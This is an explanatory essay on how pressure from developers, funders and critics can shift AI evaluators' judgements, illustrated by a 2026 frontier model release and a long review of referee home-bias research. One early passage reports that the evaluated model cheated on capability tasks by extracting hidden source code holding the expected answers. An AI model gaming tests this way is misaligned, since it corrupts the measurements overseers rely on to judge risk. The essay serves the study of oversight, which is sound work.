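# Evaluator independence when both sides of an AI oversight decision apply pressure

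## What counts as pressure on an evaluator, and how can a shift be seen?

Evaluator independence is the degree to which people who judge AI systems base their verdicts on the evidence, regardless of what those with a stake in the result want. An evaluator is anyone whose judgement decides or informs whether an AI output, a model or a company practice is acceptable. Developers, their investors and their customers usually want approval. Critics, worried funders, people whom a system may harm and some officials often want a warning or a refusal. Researchers have hardly measured how this pressure affects AI evaluators, but economists and legal scholars have spent decades measuring how similar pressure affects referees, judges, arbitrators and paid inspectors. Much of what we can say about pressure in AI oversight is therefore inferred from these older professions. "Adjudicator" is the general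 word for all these people, including AI evaluators.

In June 2026, when OpenAI was ready to release its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the US government asked the company to start with a small group of customers whom officials would approve case by case. TechSpot reported that the request stemmed from concerns at the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed but told staff it was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI maintained that Sol stayed below the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests against the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

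METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that studies what advanced AI agents can do, also evaluated Sol. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its standard rule, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheated runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said none of these was a robust measurement, but it judged, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to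 approve the post before METR could publish it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* reported that the Commerce Department cleared the full launch after its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran additional tests. By then OpenAI had openly criticised the hold for keeping its best tools from developers and companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described government and industry as negotiating access to powerful models case by case, in real time.

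OpenAI and the customers waiting for Sol wanted a favourable verdict, which put them on the pass side. Officials who preferred a delay wanted an unfavourable one, which put them on the fail side for about two weeks. All of them, governments included, were interested parties because each stood to gain or lose by the outcome. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) argues that executive-branch evaluators have every reason to test for behaviour that favours a developer, but no reason to look for hidden objectives that favour the executive branch itself. Nothing on the public record suggests that either side moved METR's judgement or the government's, but little on it could rule that out.

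### Three jobs, and what each decides

A reviewer of AI outputs judges whether an answer is acceptable, or which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgements to train models and to block harmful replies. Reviewers make a great many of these small judgements, and software now makes some of them. In the Sol preview, a larger model reviewed higher-risk conversations and could withhold a response.

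A red-teamer attacks an AI system on purpose to find its failures, and decides where to look, what counts as a failure, how serious it is and when to stop. The decision to stop is easy to overlook, but a red-teamer who stops early can hand in a clean report without writing anything false. OpenAI said it had used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack Sol, and that two more weeks of human testing would follow before launch.

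A third-party auditor is an outside organisation that checks a developer's models, claims or practices. OpenAI sorts its outside collaborations into independent evaluations of risky capabilities, reviews of its own methods, and probing by subject experts. Developers have considerable influence over when assessments happen. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, writes that developers may engage assessors at the "times and depths" most likely to produce meaningful results.

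Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research divides auditing into generating facts, as in a capability test, and analysing evidence that someone else has produced. METR did the first when it tested Sol, and it does the second when it reviews a risk report that a developer has written about itself. Pressure could affect a capability test through the choice of tasks and scoring rules, and a review through how much doubt the reviewer will tolerate.

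### The channels of pressure

Pressure is any influence from an interested party that could change an evaluator's verdict but has no bearing on whether the verdict is right. An evaluator who expects a developer to react badly is under pressure even if nobody has made a threat.

Money is the most obvious source of pressure, mostly because evaluators hope for repeat business. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Donors can create the opposite pressure, since a nonprofit that depends on gifts from people who fear AI has some reason to keep finding dangers.

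Access may matter more than money to AI auditors, because without access to the next model they have much less to audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise that access. In a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that its reliance on good relations with the companies had affected the design of the exercise, which let any of them withdraw silently. This reliance had also affected some smaller judgement calls, such as which redactions to contest. METR stands by its conclusions, but in some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.

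Career prospects can link evaluators to the companies they assess. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points to a METR assessment of Anthropic during which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The standard disclosure checklist asked only whether staff worked for the company at the same time, so the correct answer was "No". Friendships are even harder to record on a checklist. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure as a point against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Social approval can also work against developers, because an alarming verdict is the more comfortable one to give in a circle where most people expect catastrophe.

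Evaluators can also expect public blame for mistakes in either direction, whether they pass a model that later does harm or hold back a useful one over a danger that never appears. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the possibility that assessors could soften their conclusions for fear of a media backlash against the developer. Harsh scores can also hurt an evaluator's credibility. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch's scorecard marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little, and that some people at Google DeepMind then thought the scorecard less credible.

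The law can also be used to put pressure on evaluators. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models without an invitation risk legal threats as well as lost access. Some of them have therefore called for a safe harbour, a legal protection for evaluators. Invited evaluators sign contracts that can limit what they publish. OpenAI, for example, would have had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about Sol's risk that depended on non-public information.

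Persuasion, the remaining channel, is awkward because interested parties are sometimes right. A developer knows its own system better than any outside evaluator does. If its engineers point out a bug in a test task, that is evidence, and an evaluator who ignores it to look independent makes the evaluation worse. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, some to wording and some that improved the methodology. On the side pushing for a fail, a critic with a grudge may likewise have found a real flaw.

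A rough way to tell pressure from argument is to ask whether the same words would have moved the evaluator as far if they had come from a stranger with nothing to give or withhold. Any further shift is due to pressure. One message often carries both, as when a company asks for a redaction to protect a trade secret that also bears on the model's risk.

### Formal independence and independence of judgement

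Formal independence depends on who appoints the evaluator, who pays it and who can dismiss it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence in these terms, as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets a stricter standard for outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its staff and systems. It calls for them to keep full editorial control over what their published reports conclude and to take no payment that depends on the outcome. Practice has lagged behind these standards. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies had endorsed editorial independence the month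 before, and both choose who reviews them.

An evaluator's judgement is independent if the same evidence would lead it to the same conclusion whoever was watching or paying. This is possible even when the evaluator's formal position is weak. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, yet Jurkovic and colleagues report no redactions and no changed conclusions. A strong formal position does not guarantee independent judgement. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier developers' employees, though it does use significant amounts of free model time. Yet METR described making slightly different judgement calls to maintain good relationships.

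Laws and contracts can only secure an evaluator's formal independence. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that institutions should treat bias as a foreseeable condition to manage, and should not assume that organisational separation or professional credentials protect against it well enough. How much protection formal independence gives is an empirical question, and answering it requires a way to observe shifts in the evaluator's judgement.

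### Why a shift is hard to see

A shift is the difference between the verdict an evaluator gives under pressure and the one the same evidence would have received without it. If *v*(*e*, *p*) stands for the verdict on evidence *e* under pressure *p*, then

shift = *v*(*e*, *p*) − *v*(*e*, 0).

For a numerical verdict such as a time horizon, the shift is measured in hours, and for a yes-or-no verdict it is the change in the probability of a pass. An observer sees only the verdict given under pressure, not the one the evaluator would have given without it. Suppose an evaluator would approve 60 of 100 borderline systems if left alone and approves 70 under pressure. The shift is ten percentage points, but nobody could pick out the ten approvals that pressure caused.

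A shift is also different from an error. An evaluator can err by approving a system they should have rejected (a false pass) or rejecting one they should have approved (a false fail). Honest evaluators make both kinds of error without any pressure, and pressure on an overly strict evaluator may happen to produce the correct verdict. People may discover a false pass when the system does damage, but a false fail tends to stay hidden because nobody sees how the unreleased model would have behaved in use.

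Researchers have two main ways to detect whether pressure has shifted an evaluator's decisions. They can compare the decisions with known right answers and check whether the mistakes lean toward the party applying the pressure. They can also use natural experiments, in which chance or a fixed rule changes the pressure while the cases stay much the same. Sport offers many opportunities for both. Leagues play hundreds of matches a season under one set of rules, video shows afterwards whether the ball crossed the line, and the home crowd is sometimes absent for reasons unrelated to the play. Even without video, economists can compare the stoppage time that referees add when the home team is narrowly ahead and when it is narrowly behind. Courts have fewer known right answers, though an appeal or a DNA test sometimes supplies one. They do have good natural experiments, because many assign cases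 to judges by lottery and elected judges face the voters on dates unrelated to the cases before them.

AI evaluation has little of either. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. The three estimates for Sol show how much this leaves to the evaluator's judgment. METR had a standard scoring rule and published the results of the alternatives beside it. If an evaluator had instead picked a rule after seeing the numbers and reported only that one, a reader could not have told a shift from a technical preference. Readers often cannot see the evidence at all. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted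 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Natural experiments are scarce because there are few cases and the pressure hardly varies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement, and all covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. Any difference in verdicts between the two groups could therefore come from the models or from the evaluator's relationship with the developer.

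The remaining evidence is what the evaluators themselves report. METR says that it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone after OpenAI reviewed the Sol post, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But such a statement covers only edits made after a draft existed, not questions that nobody thought to ask or a draft that was mild from the start. Kalkar and colleagues cite work on forensic experts in which bias affects what people notice and which evidence they pursue, without conscious intent.

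Kalkar and colleagues call for research on when and how AI evaluators are swayed, particularly by political and ideological commitments. Until that research is done, referees and judges are the closest comparison. They provide fairly strong evidence that trained people who mean to be fair can still shift, but weak evidence of how far AI evaluators shift or which channel of pressure matters most. This is because a referee decides in seconds in front of a full stadium, while an auditor has weeks, colleagues to argue with and a confidentiality agreement.

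## How much do crowds and home clubs move referees?

A football match lasts 90 minutes, and the clock keeps running when play stops. At the end of each half, the referee adds stoppage time to make up for injuries, substitutions, goal celebrations and time-wasting. The rules list what should count but let the referee decide how much time to add. More stoppage time helps the team that is behind, because it has longer to score. A referee can therefore favour the home team without breaking any rule, by adding less time when it leads by a goal and more when it trails by one.

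Home bias means decisions by officials that favour the host team beyond what play justifies. It is hard to measure in most decisions because nobody knows how many fouls a referee should have called. Stoppage time is easier because researchers can add up the interruptions in a match and estimate how much time the referee should have added. They then compare matches in which the home team trails by one goal after 90 minutes with matches in which it leads by one. An impartial referee should add the same amount in both, after allowing for interruptions. Any gap combines two shifts, so a referee who adds six extra seconds when the home team trails and cuts seven when it leads produces a gap of 13 seconds.

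The margin has to be the same in both groups because referees also let exciting matches run on, which would be mistaken for favouritism if close matches were compared with one-sided ones. Butler, Butler and Singleton (2025), in *Objective Calls Under the Spotlight*, studied the 2022 World Cup and the 2024 European Championship, where few matches had a true home team. They found that, even after allowing for stoppages, referees added much more time in second halves than in first halves, and that at the World Cup they added more when the score was close. The unexplained time in second halves averaged as much as two minutes, according to the University of Stirling's *Football referees add unexplained additional time when results are on a knife edge*. In Germany's Bundesliga, referees added too little time, by an average of 3 minutes 16 seconds when the margin was more than one goal and 1 minute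 18 seconds in other matches, according to *Additional time error in association football is associated with interruption type* (2026).

### The Spanish study and the crowd explanation

In *Favoritism Under Social Pressure*, Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast (2005) ran the stoppage-time test on Spanish matches from the 1994/95 and 1998/99 seasons. Referees added about 110 seconds more when the home team was one goal behind than when it was one goal ahead. They showed no such bias in matches that were not close. When the rewards for winning increased, the bias changed accordingly. This looks more like favouritism than habit, since referees helped the home team only when help could change the result.

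Garicano and colleagues concluded that referees wanted to satisfy the crowd, because the bias was larger when attendance was higher. The bias was also smaller when the stadium was fuller relative to its capacity, which usually means that more visiting supporters have come. A later German study by Thomas Dohmen seemed to support this conclusion, because referees showed less bias in stadiums where a running track kept the crowd further from the pitch.

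Crowd size is not assigned at random, which weakens this argument. Big clubs draw big crowds, but they also have other ways of influencing a referee. To separate the two, researchers needed matches in which the same clubs played without crowds.

### Five leagues, with and without spectators

The Covid-19 pandemic emptied football stadiums across Europe in 2020 and 2021. *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (Békés, Borza and Fleck, 2024) covers 18,118 matches from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain over ten seasons, from 2011/12 to 2020/21. The data include each pass, foul, throw-in and substitution, timed to the second, with an event every 3.6 seconds on average. The main analysis uses the 6,667 matches that had a one-goal difference after 90 minutes and no exceptionally long interruptions.

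Their regression has this form:

stoppage time = *β* × (home team trailing) + controls + league effect + home-team effect + error.

The coefficient *β* is the number of extra seconds that referees add when the home team trails instead of leading. The most important control is an estimate of how long the ball was out of play in the second half, which averaged 21 minutes. Other controls are the numbers of cards, fouls, substitutions and goals, the stage of the season, and whether the league used video review. Trailing teams attack more, and referees may let a promising attack finish before they blow the whistle, which would add time without any bias toward the home team. Békés and colleagues therefore controlled for how far up the pitch the losing team was passing during stoppage time. Because the regression includes a home-team effect, it compares home matches in which a club trails with home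 matches in which the same club leads.

The raw gap was 12.4 seconds, and it was 13.4 seconds (standard error 1.65) with all the controls, so differences in interruptions explain none of the gap. Stoppage time in these matches averaged a little over four minutes, and thirteen seconds is about 5% of that.

It is also about an eighth of the Spanish estimate. When Békés and colleagues ran Garicano and colleagues' core model on the newer matches, they got nearly the same result as with their own, so the method does not explain the difference. They suggest that Spanish referees in the 1990s may have had less oversight, but they could not get the data to check. Dohmen estimated 20 seconds for German matches between 1992 and 2004, and the newer German estimate is 16. The Spanish estimate of 110 seconds therefore looks exceptional, and 10 to 20 seconds seems a better guide to how much top referees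 shift.

The gap was 13.7 seconds with spectators and about one second less in empty stadiums. Békés and colleagues concluded that crowd size was very unlikely to be the cause, but their estimate of the change is imprecise. Its standard error is 5.08 seconds, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 11 seconds to a rise of about 9. If the gap did fall by 11 seconds, crowds would account for four-fifths of the bias, and about three seconds would remain without them. The result is therefore better evidence that home bias can exist without a crowd than that crowds have no effect.

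### The pull of successful clubs

If the crowd is not responsible, the obvious candidate is the home club. Békés and colleagues could not observe what clubs said or did to referees, so they used success as a stand-in for influence. Clubs that finished in the top six of their league had a home bias of about 23 seconds, compared with 11 for the rest. The bias was about 30 seconds when the top club hosted the bottom one and roughly zero when the bottom club hosted the top one. The pattern was similar when they ranked clubs by revenue, player market value, or Elo rating, a measure of past results.

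This could explain why earlier researchers blamed the crowd. In the newer data, the home team, the league, the season and the popularity of the visitors together account for 75% of the variation in how full the stadiums were. The evidence from running tracks has a similar problem, because none of Germany's top six clubs has a track and some weaker clubs do. The apparent effect of a distant crowd may therefore be due to the club being less important.

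A host club could influence a referee in several ways. Referees often spend the whole match day on the club's premises, where its staff look after them, and gifts are not uncommon. During the match, famous players and managers argue with them at close range. Békés and colleagues suspect that referees unconsciously favour whoever is more persuasive.

They also checked whether referees who favoured big clubs got better appointments. The most prestigious work for a European referee is in the Champions League and the Europa League, where the top clubs play and have some informal say over appointments. If referees were trading favours for these jobs, the more biased ones should have received more of them. In data on 179 referees, bias in one season did not predict European appointments in the next. This is evidence against one kind of career reward, though a referee might still hope for other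 kinds or fear a big club's complaints.

The host-club explanation also has a gap. Successful clubs have more television viewers and journalists following them, even when the stadium is closed. Békés and colleagues note that a mistake against a small team may go unpunished while the same mistake against a top team may receive "massive media coverage". A referee in an empty stadium could therefore still have been responding to pressure from viewers and the press.

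The host-club finding is at best suggestive for AI evaluators. Outside auditors working in a developer's offices are somewhat like a referee who spends the day as the club's guest. That similarity is a good reason to check for shifts in the auditors' small discretionary choices, but we can't use it to estimate how large those shifts would be.

### Cards and fouls in empty stadiums

Studies of punishments have mostly supported the crowd explanation. In February 2007, a police officer died in a riot around a match in Catania, and the Italian government began to enforce stadium safety rules that it had let clubs ignore. Clubs that failed the rules had to play at home without spectators. *Behavior under Social Pressure* (Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks 2007, published in *Economics Letters* in 2010) compared 21 of these matches with the rest of the season in Italy's top two divisions.

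Without spectators, referees called about 1.2 more fouls per match against the home team and 2.8 fewer against the away team. They gave both teams fewer yellow cards, but the drop was larger for the away team by about 0.6 of a card. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks estimate the bias at 20% to 70%, depending on the punishment. Their estimates barely changed when they compared the same referee with and without spectators. The referees were well-paid professionals whom the league's observers watched closely, which makes it harder to attribute the result to incompetence.

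Covid-19 later provided a much larger sample. Bryson, Dolton and colleagues (2021), in *Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions*, studied 6,481 matches from 23 leagues in 17 countries, 1,498 of them played behind closed doors. All the matches came from the 2019/20 season, so rule changes between seasons could not distort the comparison. Referees normally give more yellow cards to away teams, and without spectators the gap narrowed by about a third of a card per match, almost entirely because away teams received fewer cards. Bryson and colleagues found no significant change in final scores after controlling for the teams and the referee.

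Their results complicate the crowd explanation, because ordinary variation in attendance had no significant effect on the gap in cards and only the complete absence of spectators did. Perhaps a half-full stadium is already loud enough to influence a referee, or perhaps something else about an empty stadium matters, such as how players behave when they can hear each other and the referee.

Ice hockey followed the same pattern. Guérette, Blais and Fiset (2021), in *The absence of fans removes the home advantage associated with penalties called*, studied 547 playoff games in North America's National Hockey League. Referees penalised away teams more than home teams when there was a crowd, but without one the difference was not significant. Leitner, Daumann and colleagues (2022) reviewed pandemic research on football in *The cauldron has cooled down*. They report that home advantage shrank in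 most studies and that referee bias was one of the main reasons. But another review, *The impact of crowd effects on home advantage of football matches* (2023), mentions a Bundesliga study that found no evidence that referees became fairer in empty stadiums.

### Why cards are harder to interpret

A card depends on what the player did and how the referee judged it, and a crowd can change both. Suppose a visiting team receives 2.3 yellow cards per match with spectators and 2.0 without. The difference could arise because the referee is more lenient without a crowd, or because the visitors commit fewer bad fouls when nobody is jeering at them. Crowds do affect players. Békés and colleagues cite research in which African players performed better when the stands were empty. Cards in the same match also depend on one another, since a referee who has just punished one team may be more willing to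 punish the other to compensate.

Stoppage time is less open to this problem. Players can waste time, but the match record shows how much, so a regression can control for it. No comparable record shows how many yellow cards a team deserved.

Researchers who study cards have tried to rule out changes in play indirectly. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks looked at shots on and off target, tackles, tackle success, passing accuracy and possession, and found no sign that the missing crowd affected home and away players differently. But four of these six measures came from a source that covered only the top division, which supplied seven of the 21 empty-stadium matches. A sample that small could easily miss a real change. Bryson and colleagues relied on the unchanged scores, but a team can tackle more cautiously without scoring or conceding more goals.

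### The crowd-noise experiment

An experiment avoids the problem by showing every referee the same play. In *The influence of crowd noise and experience upon refereeing decisions in football*, Nevill, Balmer and Williams (2002) recruited 40 qualified referees from a club in the English Midlands and showed them 47 challenges from a Premier League match between Liverpool, the home team, and Leicester City. They randomly assigned 22 referees to watch with the crowd audible and 18 to watch in silence. The tape stopped just before it showed the match referee's decision, and each participant had six seconds to choose between a home foul, an away foul, no foul and "uncertain".

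Referees who heard the crowd called an average of 12.5 fouls against Liverpool, the home team, 15.5% fewer than the 14.8 called by those who watched in silence. Fouls against Leicester hardly differed, at 9.9 with noise and 9.3 without. The noise group also chose "uncertain" twice as often, 7.4 times against 3.7. The noise seems to have discouraged referees from penalizing the home team more than it encouraged them to penalize the visitors. Nevill and colleagues interpret this as avoidance, since making a bad call is stressful and a referee can escape the crowd's anger by not making the unpopular call.

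The effect of noise did not depend on the referees' experience, which ranged up to 43 years, although 40 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from experience. The challenges were hard to judge, and the 40 referees were not unanimous on any of them. The noise group's decisions closely matched those of the official who had refereed the match in front of the real crowd.

This is the most direct evidence that crowds can move referees, because no host club was present and the play was identical. But the study was small and covered only one match, its participants had nothing at stake, and the difference in home fouls only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. A later experiment used clips from 56 Bundesliga matches, so it did not depend on the peculiarities of one game. Its participants were more likely to award yellow cards when they heard noise, according to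 *Searching for Judgment Biases Among Elite Basketball Referees* (Morgulev, Azar and colleagues, 2018).

Crowd noise can shift a referee's decisions even if the referee isn't afraid of the crowd. In *Crowd noise as a cue in referee decisions contributes to the home advantage*, Unkelbach and Memmert (2010) argue that noise carries information because crowds tend to shout more at worse fouls. A referee who did not see a challenge clearly therefore has some reason to listen. But most of the crowd supports one team and shouts louder for its own players, so relying on the noise biases decisions in that team's favor.

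### Graded calls in basketball

Basketball, unlike football, has a large set of calls with official right answers. Since 2015 the National Basketball Association (NBA) has reviewed the last two minutes of close games and published whether each call was correct and which violations the referees missed. *The Effect of the Crowd on Home Bias* (Gong, 2022) compared regular-season games from 2017 to 2020 with games played in empty arenas in 2020–21, and found that the crowd did not cause referees to treat home and away teams differently. However, Békés and colleagues point out that Gong found no home bias with spectators present, so the empty arenas had no bias to remove. The result shows that a loud crowd need not produce a bias, but it cannot identify the cause where a bias exists.

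A longer run of the same reports is less reassuring. Pelechrinis (2023), in *Quantifying implicit biases in refereeing using NBA referees as a testbed*, used the seasons from 2015 to 2022 and included the playoffs. He subtracted the mistaken calls and missed violations that hurt the home team from those that helped it, and used simulations to estimate the difference expected by chance. From 2015 to 2019, the difference favored home teams by about 97 decisions more than expected in the regular season and by 41 more in the playoffs, which had far fewer games. The relative bias was 1.5% in the regular season and 9.4% in the playoffs. The regular-season bias is small enough that Gong's shorter sample might have missed it.

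From 2020 to 2022, the bias was close to zero in the regular season and about 2% in the playoffs, and neither figure differed significantly from chance. The timing is consistent with an effect of empty arenas, but the league also began letting coaches challenge one call per game in the 2020 season, and Pelechrinis could not separate the two effects.

These reports also show that when NBA referees called a violation in the last two minutes, they were right more than 95% of the time, but they missed about a fifth of the violations that took place. Someone who checked only the calls they made would have found them almost faultless. In the crowd-noise experiment, too, the effect appeared mainly in fouls that referees did not call. Pressure on AI red-teamers may likewise work mainly through the leads they do not pursue, though this is a guess that would need to be tested.

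### Who causes the shift

The evidence that crowds and home clubs influence referees is strong. Researchers have found home bias in several countries and sports, using methods with different weaknesses. The bias is largest where the official has discretion and the decision could affect the result. In Spain it vanished once a match was no longer close, and in the NBA it was several times larger in the playoffs. The best estimates for top professionals are modest. A team that is behind after 90 minutes still draws or wins in about 7% of matches, so Békés and colleagues calculate that the extra time a leading club receives would change the outcome in about 0.7% of them.

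The evidence is much less clear on whether the crowd or the home club causes the shift. The stoppage-time and card studies measure different decisions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A referee judges a tackle in an instant, often without a clear view, so crowd noise could sway the decision. Stoppage time builds up over the half, which gives the referee longer to think, so noise may matter less and the club's standing more. No study has tested this explanation directly. The card results may instead reflect changes in the players, or the stoppage-time study may have had too few empty-stadium matches to detect a real crowd effect.

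Based on the experiment, crowd noise probably changes some foul calls. The host club's influence is plausible but less certain, because researchers have inferred it from league rankings and have never varied it in an experiment. A direct test would have to change how referees spend the match day without changing the crowd, for example by keeping referees away from the host club's staff at randomly chosen matches.

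## What do referees do when both teams press them?

A home crowd pushes a referee mostly in one direction. Officials in American football also hear from both teams at close range, because each team's players and coaches stand along their own sideline and shout for decisions. The rules keep the players and coaches between the two 32-yard lines, the middle 36 yards of a 100-yard field. An official judging a play near one sideline has one team's bench beside him and the other's across the field.

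Lopez (2016), in *Persuaded under Pressure*, used this layout as a natural experiment. Teams run plays toward both sides, so the same officials judge the same kinds of foul near different benches. The data cover regular-season National Football League (NFL) games from 2010 to 2014. NPR's *Study* put the sample at more than 82,000 plays, with 1,400 penalty calls close to one sideline or the other. A penalty usually takes yards from the team that committed the foul. Lopez chose fouls that officials have some discretion in calling: holding an opponent, interfering with a player who is trying to catch a pass, and aggressive fouls by the defence. A typical example is the late hit. The tackle is legal while the opponent is on the field and illegal once he has stepped off it, so the call can depend on a fraction of a second.

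The model has this form:

log-odds of a penalty = *β* × (play toward the attacking team's bench) + *f*(position on the field),

with a separate curve *f* for each side of the field. The curves allow the gap between the sidelines to change as play approaches a goal line, where no coaches are standing. Lopez, in *Refs*, a set of slides on the work, adds that the direction of a play was not associated with the score or the stage of the attack, which makes the two sides easier to compare.

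Officials called pass interference and aggressive fouls against the defence more often when the play went toward the attacking team's bench. On running plays, they called holding against the attacking team more often near the defending team's bench. In both cases, calls tended to favour the team whose bench was nearer. According to WTOP's *Whose side are you on?* (2017), the difference between sidelines was larger between the 32-yard lines, and it shrank and sometimes reversed near the goal lines. The sideline difference was also several times larger than the difference between home and away teams.

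### How well the sideline finding holds up

Football Zebras, a site about officiating, objects in *Study that claims to reveal officials' bias reveals the study has bias* that the effect is tiny. Lopez and a co-author had written in a popular article that officials called defensive penalties about 50% more often along the attacking team's sideline. Football Zebras calculates that this amounts to less than one foul over the 160 or so plays of a game. The difference is probably much smaller than that. Five seasons contain 1,280 regular-season games, so 1,400 calls is about one per game, and if they split three to two, the team with the nearer bench would gain one extra call every four or five games. That will seldom decide a game, but because these fouls are rare, an official could become much more willing to call them without adding many calls to the total.

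Football Zebras also cites the league's own grades, according to which officials are correct more than 97% of the time and make fewer than five wrong or borderline calls per game. These grades can't settle whether officials favor a bench, because an overall accuracy rate doesn't show which way the errors lean, and even two or three doubtful calls a game are more than enough to include a bias of a fifth of a call.

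The objection about players is more serious. A defender near the opposing bench may hear taunts and play more roughly, in which case the official is right to call more fouls there. The peak near midfield doesn't rule this out, because the coaches and players who might persuade an official there could also provoke an opponent. Lopez replied that rougher play could not explain the holding calls. But the holding result is among the weakest in the study. The overall difference between the sidelines was not statistically significant, although its variation along the field was. Lopez also did not check whether the calls were correct.

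The difference in penalty rates is therefore real for pass interference and aggressive fouls, and officials probably cause part of it, but nobody has shown how much. The crowd-noise experiment by Nevill and colleagues, which showed every referee the same play, makes an effect on officials more believable. The NFL could test the sideline effect similarly by having graders judge the plays on silent video and comparing their verdicts with the calls on each side.

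### Compensating calls in football

A compensating call is a decision that becomes more likely because an earlier one went the other way. It therefore depends on what the referee has already decided, whereas giving way to the nearest bench does not. After a match between Juventus and Bologna in August 2023, Bologna's team manager asked the referee why he had not awarded Bologna a penalty. The referee answered that he had not given one to Juventus earlier, according to an Italian newspaper report quoted in *Inequity Aversion in Subjective Evaluations* (Morabito and Scoppa, 2024).

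In football, unlike its American namesake, a penalty is a shot at goal that the referee awards to the team that suffered the foul. Morabito and Scoppa studied 21,420 matches from the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2012/13 and 2023/24. They used live commentary to divide each match into 100 slices of about a minute, and estimated

chance of a home penalty = *β*₁ × (home penalties so far) + *β*₂ × (away penalties so far) + controls.

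The controls include the score, shots, fouls, betting odds and the referee's identity. If referees judge each incident on its merits, both coefficients should be zero. If they compensate, *β*₁ should be negative and *β*₂ positive. Morabito and Scoppa found this pattern for both penalties and red cards. The changes below are in percentage points, scaled to a whole match.

| Decision | Average per match | Change after an earlier one for the same team | Change after an earlier one for the opponent |
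|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty awarded to home team | 0.18 | −6.4 | +3.8 |
| Penalty awarded to away team | 0.13 | −4.9 | +2.2 |
| Red card for home team | 0.09 | −7.2 | +5.6 |
| Red card for away team | 0.12 | −8.8 | +7.0 |

A home team is about a third less likely than usual to get a penalty if it has already had one, and about a fifth more likely if the visitors have had one.

Referees also add more stoppage time when either team trails by a goal. Compared with level matches, they played about 23 seconds more when the home team trailed and about 10 seconds more when the away team did. The 13-second gap matches the home bias that Békés and colleagues found, which was larger for successful clubs. But a referee who only wanted to please the home crowd would cut time when the away team trailed, not add it. Morabito and Scoppa infer that referees want to give either team a chance to equalise.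 The added time may also make up for time-wasting by the leading team, since the regression controls for substitutions, injuries, cards and video reviews, but not for slow throw-ins and goal kicks.

Morabito and Scoppa also describe an experiment that Henning Plessner and Tilmann Betsch published in 2001. Referees and players watched 20 video scenes from a match and decided each one as if they were refereeing. Some scenes showed doubtful fouls in the two penalty areas, and Plessner and Betsch varied the order of these scenes. Participants who had already awarded a team a penalty were less likely to award it another and more likely to award one to its opponent. Critics objected that the participants faced little pressure and watched from the sideline rather than from a referee's position. These objections are reasons to doubt the size of the effect on a real pitch, but changes in play cannot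 explain the result because the players on the tape could not react to the participants' decisions.

### Evening up in ice hockey

A penalty in ice hockey usually sends the offender off for two minutes, giving the other team an extra skater. A typical game has only seven or eight penalties, so players and spectators can easily keep count. In *Reversal of fortune*, Abrevaya and McCulloch (2014) analysed every penalty in the National Hockey League (NHL) from 1995/96 to 2001/02 to see whether it was a "reverse call", one against the team that had not received the previous penalty. The data set has 57,883 such observations, according to *Parallel Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2013), which reuses it. Reverse calls were common, and some referees made more of them than others. Pantle reports in *Analysis of Holding Penalties in the National Football League* that the first two penalties went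 against opposite teams in nearly two-thirds of hockey games. If each team were equally likely to receive each penalty, the share would be half.

Referees seem to respond to the running penalty count as well as the last call. Beaudoin, Schulte and Swartz, in *Biased Penalty Calls in the National Hockey League*, examined 5,640 matches from 2009/10 to 2013/14. Halfway through a game between evenly matched teams, with scores and penalties level, the home team had a 47% chance of receiving the next penalty. That chance rose to 66% if the visitors had received three more penalties than the home team.

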